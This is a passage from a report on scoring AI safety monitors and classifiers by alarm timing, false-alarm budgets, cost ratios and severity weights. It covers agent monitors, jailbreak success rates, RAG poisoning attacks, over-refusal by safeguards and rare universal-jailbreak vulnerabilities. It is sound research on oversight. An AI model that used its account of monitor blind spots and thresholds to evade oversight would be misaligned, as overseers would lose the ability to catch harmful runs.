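Here t* is the message at which the first alarm comes, W is the window and α is 10%. Any alarm on a harmless run still counts as false.

The next table shows four monitors on the half of the benchmark in which the harm builds up over several requests. The language model Gemma 4 did the scoring each time.

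| What the monitor judges | AUROC | Caught within the budget | First alarm inside the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message alone | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| The intent of the whole conversation | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The agent's latest action, given the whole conversation | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Passages extracted from the conversation | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% |

The monitor with the highest AUROC and the most catches had the worst timing. Nearly all the badly timed alarms were early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. The figures in the last column are somewhat inflated because Pramod and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same runs. Choosing them on separate runs lowered the figures by about 12 points on average.

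All-or-nothing credit is a debatable way to score timing. An alarm one message before the window gets the same credit as no alarm, though it could still prevent the harm. An early alarm does little damage if it only prompts a quick look by a reviewer, but if it ends the run, the operator may have stopped someone who had done nothing wrong. The exact start of the window is also uncertain. When two different language models labelled 40 runs, their labels matched on the exact message 67.5% of the time. When Pramod and colleagues accepted alarms up to four messages early, the scores of five monitors rose by 14 to 27 points, but their order did not change.

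Whether an alarm is false can depend on the monitor's purpose. With most of the language models tested, monitors that judge the agent's actions raised an alarm on 28% to 48% of runs where the agent refused the first harmful request. Pramod and colleagues count these as false alarms because the agent did nothing harmful, but an operator trying to find malicious users might count them as correct.

The probe of Alfano and colleagues also caught most harmful runs but was less reliable on timing. At the 5% setting, it flagged 94% of harmful runs. Its first alarm came in the first harmful passage in 56% of harmful runs, before it in 10% and after it in 28%. The labels do not mark when the harm was complete, so some of the later alarms may still have been in time.

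### What published scores leave out

Papers on safety classifiers usually report accuracy or F1 on single prompts and answers. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall (the share of harmful cases caught) and precision (the share of alarms that are correct). Pramod and colleagues avoid F1 because precision depends on the base rate. Monitor B from the first worked example catches 80% of harmful cases and flags 1% of harmless ones. Its F1 is 0.88 if half the cases are harmful and 0.14 if 0.1% are.

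F1 can also hide which kind of error a classifier makes. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen et al., 2026) tested 18 safety classifiers on prompts, reasoning and final answers. The best F1 on prompts was 91.2%, from PolyGuard-8B. About 57% of the prompts are unsafe, so a classifier that flagged every prompt would score about 73%, and six of the 18 classifiers scored lower than that. A classifier that caught 57% of the unsafe prompts and never raised a false alarm would get the same score as one that flagged everything.

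Wu and colleagues also use false alarm and miss rates, which would distinguish these two. But these rates are available for each classifier only at its built-in threshold. If one classifier flags 3% of harmless prompts and misses 20% of harmful ones, and another flags 8% and misses 10%, an operator with a 1% budget cannot tell from these rates which to choose.

False alarm rates on their own can be misleading too. In the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), Llama-Guard-3-8B flagged an average of less than 0.1% of requests and answers across five mostly harmless data sets. Its F1 on the *TRACE* prompts was 73.1%, which means it missed about 42% of the unsafe prompts if its false alarm rate was equally low there. In *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark of agents that go wrong, one guard had the opposite problem, catching 86% of the bad runs but flagging 78% of the harmless ones.

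Researchers who want a single number can compute AUROC over only the false alarm rates that an operator might accept. On a set of short cybersecurity requests, Alfano and colleagues' probe had a higher AUROC over all false alarm rates than three language models used as monitors, but all three did better than the probe when the researchers counted only rates up to 10%.

An operator also cannot learn from single-prompt results how often a long session will set off an alarm, or whether the alarm will come in time. Publishing the score of every message would help more than another summary measure. Pramod and colleagues plan to release all their raw scores, so that others can apply a different threshold, budget or window without rerunning the monitors. An operator could use these scores to compare monitors at its own budget, but would still need harmless cases from its own traffic to set the threshold.

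## Who sets the costs, and how much they change the ranking

With a monitor's raw scores, an operator can compare thresholds at any cost ratio, but it still has to choose a ratio. It can work out the cost of review time from its payroll, but not knowing the cost of missed harms is a serious problem for ranking monitors by cost. Even so, a rough ratio is often enough to decide which monitor is better.

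### Review time, lost service and missed harm

The cost of reviewing an alarm is the reviewer's time multiplied by their wage, and reviewers can spend much of that time on false alarms. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examined 510 alarms from mainstream agent monitors, in four combinations of monitor and data set. Between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms were false. Raising the threshold would not have separated true alarms from false ones well, because the two often had similar scores.

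When 57.9% of alarms are false, reviewers read about 2.4 alarms for each genuine one. If reading an agent's run takes 15 minutes at $50 an hour, finding a genuine alarm costs about $30. That is a low price for stopping a data theft but a high one for stopping a badly worded email. The cost would be higher in real traffic, where unsafe runs are rarer than in benchmarks.

False alarms also reduce trust. Yan and colleagues cite evidence that people who see many false warnings become less willing to respond to later warnings. The thousandth false alarm may therefore do more harm than the first, because it makes a reviewer more likely to dismiss a genuine alarm.

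When a filter blocks or weakens an answer, users bear most of the harm, and some are also charged for the refusal. Anthropic charges for refusals by three of its classifiers even if the model has not yet written anything. These classifiers cover biology, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and the development of advanced language models. In other categories, requests stopped before the model writes anything are free. Anthropic says that charging disrupts coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that it charges only in the categories with the lowest false alarm rates.

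This cost also varies between groups of users. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) compared four open models with versions whose refusal mechanism had been removed, using 1,800 harmless but sensitive-sounding prompts in six languages. An AI judge chose the more helpful answer. In most of the other languages, it preferred the modified version more often than it did in English. Speakers of many of these languages therefore lost more helpfulness to the safeguards, and they also got less protection from harmful answers.

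Refusals explained only part of the difference. On two of the three sets of prompts, refusal rates were similar across languages, but the safeguarded models' answers lost more practical detail in other languages. An operator that counts only refusals would miss this. The study examined safety training rather than separate classifiers, and GPT-4o translated the prompts, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

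A miss often harms someone who is neither the operator nor the user, such as the person who receives a phishing email. An operator that counts only its own losses will therefore tend to set the cost ratio too low, unless lawsuits or damage to its reputation make up the difference.

### A worked example with prices

Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, gives a worked example with stated prices. A company uses a language model to draft replies to customers, and 2% of the drafts address the wrong person. A monitor flags suspicious drafts for a senior employee to review. A missed error costs $50, and a needless review costs $0.42, which is 30 seconds at $50 an hour. The cost per 1,000 drafts is

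$$1000\,\big[\,50\,p\,(1-h) + 0.42\,(1-p)\,f\,\big]$$

where p is the share of drafts with an error, and h and f are, as before, the shares of errors caught and of correct drafts flagged.

Without a monitor, 20 errors reach customers and cost $1,000. The best monitor uses the language model's activations, catches about 99% of errors and raises almost no false alarms, which cuts the cost to $8.96. Munigety also considers a hand-written rule that analyses the sentence and is assumed to fail on 5% of drafts. If the system flags a draft only when both monitors flag it, it catches at most 94% of errors, so the cost is at least $60.

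The $8.96 excludes the time spent reviewing correct alarms. About 20 such reviews at 42 cents each add $8.30, which nearly doubles the cost. Munigety calculates that the monitor is worth using if a missed error costs more than 5 cents. Including the extra review time raises that break-even point to about 47 cents, still far below $50.

The ranking of the monitors depends only on the cost ratio multiplied by the odds of an error, p/(1 − p), so doubling the cost of a miss has the same effect on the ranking as doubling the odds. Munigety varied the error rate, and the last row of the table follows from this relationship.

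| Cost of a missed error | Error rate | Cost ratio × odds | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 0.5% | 0.6 | Activation monitor alone |
| $50 | 2% | 2.4 | Activation monitor alone |
| $50 | 10% | 13 | Activation monitor alone |
| $50 | 20% | 30 | Flag if either monitor objects |
| $613 | 2% | 30 | Flag if either monitor objects |

At an error rate of 2%, the best choice changes when a missed error costs somewhere between $270 and $610. A company that doesn't know whether the cost is $20 or $200 therefore doesn't need to find out. (Munigety writes that requiring both monitors to object becomes better at much higher cost ratios, but the formula implies the opposite.)

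AUROC would not have helped with this choice, since all ten activation features tested as monitors had an AUROC of 1.00. But the prices are assumptions, and the language model was GPT-2 small, which is tiny by current standards, so the example shows how to do the calculation but doesn't estimate what a real company would save.

### How the response changes the cost

The cost of an alarm depends on what happens after it. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (Theron, 2026) measured this cost instead of assuming it. Four open models solved maths problems step by step, with instructions to recheck their work when confidence was low. After one step, Theron inserted a note giving 10% confidence in the work so far, as a monitor's alarm might. The table compares the results with those for a note giving 95% confidence.

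| Model | Gain when the step was wrong | Loss when the step was right | Share of alarms that must be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 35.0 points | 9.0 points | 20.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.0 points | 5.8 points | 27.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9 points | 22.8 points | 58.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.5 points | 11.0 points | 81.4% |

The last column is the break-even point, which is the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. A monitor whose alarms are correct half the time would help Phi-4 and Qwen but harm Llama and Mistral. Removing the instruction to recheck raises the break-even point to 44.6% for Phi-4 and lowers it to 67.3% for Mistral. The Phi-4 figures come from only 25 problems. Theron placed the note exactly at the first error, which a real monitor would not always do, so the true break-even points are probably higher.

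Anthropic's documents on its deployed classifiers show how much the response matters in a commercial product. Its first constitutional classifiers blocked suspicious exchanges. Anthropic reports that they cut the success rate of jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%, but raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* says these increases made the system less practical to deploy. The two-stage system described earlier refused 0.05% of harmless queries and adds only about 1% to computing costs.

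If answering a query costs 1 cent, the first system added $2,370 in computing and 3,800 refusals per million harmless queries. Computing was therefore the larger cost unless each refusal costs more than about 62 cents. Accuracy does not include computing costs.

For Claude Fable 5, launched in June 2026, Anthropic chose to reroute flagged requests. When a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is told. This happened in less than 5% of sessions. Anthropic says rerouting is a far better experience than a refusal. It deliberately made the classifiers too broad so that it could release the model sooner.

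| Response to a flag | Main cost of a false alarm | Reported or assumed figure |
|---|---|---|
| Block | The user gets no answer | 0.38 points more refusals, 23.7% more computing |
| Check again, then block | Extra computing, and occasionally a refusal | 0.05% refused, about 1% more computing |
| Reroute to a weaker model | A worse answer | Under 5% of sessions |
| Human review | Reviewer's time and a delay | $0.42 per review (assumed) |

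The share of sessions rerouted is about a hundred times the share of harmless queries that the two-stage system refuses. These shares aren't strictly comparable, because a session can contain many queries and some of the rerouted requests were harmful. Even so, an operator can tolerate many more false alarms if each one only makes the answer slightly worse.

Independent tests give some idea of how refusals and rerouting affect a model's scores. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* (DeepLearning.AI, 2026) reports that when developers used the model through its programming interface, a flag led to an outright refusal unless they had turned on rerouting. The model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, presumably because refused questions counted as wrong. On Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks the model answered itself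 and 17.6% on rerouted tasks. The rerouted tasks may have been harder or easier than the others, so the loss from rerouting could be larger or smaller than this gap of about 5 points.

Rerouting also makes a correct alarm less valuable than it would be with a block, which prevents the model from helping at all, because the weaker model may still give a harmful answer if its own safeguards fail.

### Disagreement over the weights

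Different groups can want to weigh errors differently, as the first weeks of Fable 5 showed. One of its safeguards limited help with developing advanced language models without telling the user. Anthropic expected it to affect only about 0.03% of traffic, but users objected. Fortune (2026) reported that the company then made the safeguard visible and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff". A hidden false alarm can do more harm than a visible one because the user relies on a weakened answer without knowing to look elsewhere.

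On 12 June, the US government put export controls on the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the model returned the next day with a new cybersecurity classifier. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, Anthropic admitted that this classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding. In August, the company relaxed the biology safeguards.

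So within about two months, one company accepted more false alarms in one area and fewer in another. A published evaluation with a single cost ratio would soon have been out of date, unlike one that gave error rates at several thresholds.

### How bad is a miss?

It is hard to decide how heavily to weight a miss, partly because the same answer can be harmless for one person and dangerous for another. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran et al., 2025) collected health and financial advice from three leading language models. An AI judge rated the answers for safety from 1 to 7, with or without a description of the user. Without one, the average rating was about 5, or "safe". When the description was of a highly vulnerable user, such as someone with heavy debts and little support, the same answers averaged about 3, or "somewhat unsafe".

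The researchers did not check these ratings against a large set of human ones, so the two-point gap is a rough estimate. But it appeared with all three models and for both kinds of advice, and adding details about the user to the prompt did not fully close it. A classifier that sees only the text cannot assign the right severity to such cases, however carefully someone chooses the weights.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as harm. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the rest took their definition from earlier work or left the definition to the program that judged the answers.

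Wan and colleagues then ran eight such programs on the same 1,040 answers from two Llama models. The share of answers classified as harmful ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the program, and the model rated weaker could also change.

| Judged by | Llama-2 answers judged harmful | Llama-3 answers judged harmful |
|---|---|---|
| One of the researchers | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
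| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

Some of this disagreement comes from different values and some from error. OpenAI Moderation flagged many refusals because they mentioned bombs, whereas the HarmBench classifier missed 14 answers to requests for misinformation.

### When the weights matter

Severity weights sometimes make very little difference. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) tested a system that answers questions about UK building rules, including cases where an attacker had planted false documents. Before the test runs, the study weighted each of 150 questions 3 (life safety), 2 (compliance) or 1 (general). The weights changed the error rate by only about 4%, and in most runs the change was within the margin of error.

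A short formula explains why. If question i has weight w_i, and e_i is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, then

$$\text{weighted error rate} - \text{ordinary error rate} = \frac{\text{cov}(w,e)}{\bar w}$$

where cov(w, e) is the covariance between weights and errors and w̄ is the average weight. Weighting therefore has no effect if errors are equally common on serious and minor questions, which was nearly true here. The average weight was also 2.57, so even if every error had been on a life-safety question, the error rate would have risen by only 17% (3/2.57).

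More than half the questions must have been about life safety for the average to be that high. We can therefore infer little from the result about tests in which serious cases are rare and count a thousand times as much as others.

The treatment of refusals mattered far more in the same study. With one defence, which removed documents from unapproved sources, 2.3% of attacks succeeded, and the system answered every question and got 85.7% right. With all three defences, no attack succeeded, but the system answered only 20% of questions and got 16.7% right. A ranking based on attack success alone would put the system with all three defences first, even though it left most questions unanswered.

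Fairly small changes in the weights can also change the ranking. Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Read the Scene, Not the Script*, tested 12 language models on harmful requests in innocent wording and harmless requests in alarming wording. Their results can be used to find the best model for each weight w, where answering a harmful request counts w times as much as refusing a harmless one.

| Weight w | Best model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
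|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.31 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 78.3% | 5.3% |
| 0.31 to 0.64 | QwQ-32B | 65.4% | 9.3% |
| 0.64 to 2.29 | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 20.3% | 38.2% |
| Above 2.29 | GPT-OSS-20B | 16.8% | 46.2% |

Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct ranks first if a harmful answer and a refusal count equally, but GPT-OSS-20B ranks first if a harmful answer counts three times as much. Seven of the 12 models can be ruled out at any weight, because for each of them another model is at least as good on both error rates and better on one. A developer who knows only that w, the weight of a harmful answer relative to a refusal, is above 2.29 can also choose GPT-OSS-20B without knowing the exact value.

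Like the weights for Gemini's classifiers, these apply to rates. At a base rate of 0.1%, w = 2.29 therefore means that one harmful answer is about 2,300 times as bad as one needless refusal. The researchers also deliberately made the requests misleading, so error rates on ordinary traffic would differ, and the ranking might too.

### The case for keeping accuracy

Accuracy has advantages over a weighted cost. Two teams using the same test set can compare results without agreeing on how to weight each type of error, and calculating accuracy takes no extra work. Accuracy is also harder to adjust after the fact, whereas a team that chose w after seeing the results could rank any of the four models in the last table first.

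Measuring accuracy also involves value judgements. It weights both kinds of error equally, and it depends on labels that reflect someone's definition of harm. Wan and colleagues used an AI judge that rated harm from 1 to 5. The attack success rate was 4.6% when they counted ratings of 3 or more, and 1.3% when they counted only ratings of 5. A team could adjust that cutoff after seeing the results as easily as it could adjust a cost ratio.

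The best protection is to publish the number of errors of each type at each level of severity. Readers can then calculate accuracy, or apply their own weights to the errors, without running the test again. If the authors also want to name a winner, they can report the range of weights for which it wins, or use the bounded scores described earlier. If they want a single number, they can fix the weights before the test, as He did. They can still report accuracy, which gives every error equal weight.

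### Rare, catastrophic misses

Averages become unreliable when most of the expected cost comes from a few events. Anthropic's testers made 198,000 attempts to get past the two-stage classifiers and found one high-risk vulnerability, or about 5 per million attempts. Because they found only one, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.13 to 28 per million. If each such vulnerability causes $10 million of damage, the expected cost per attempt is between about $1.30 and $280.

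Another classifier with three vulnerabilities in the same number of attempts would have three times the estimated cost, but a difference of two events could easily be chance. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million attempts with no successes. That number assumes the attempts are independent and resemble those of real attackers, but testers often try variations of the same idea. An attacker who finds one vulnerability can also use it many times, so the damage may not be proportional to the number of misses.

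Developers could therefore report catastrophic misses separately instead of averaging them with ordinary errors. They could first rule out classifiers with known serious vulnerabilities, then compare the rest by the cost of their more common errors. They can also measure how much work it takes to break a classifier. Anthropic says it aims to make any remaining universal jailbreaks for Fable 5, which work on many requests, so slow and expensive to find that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. An outside bug bounty found no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test.
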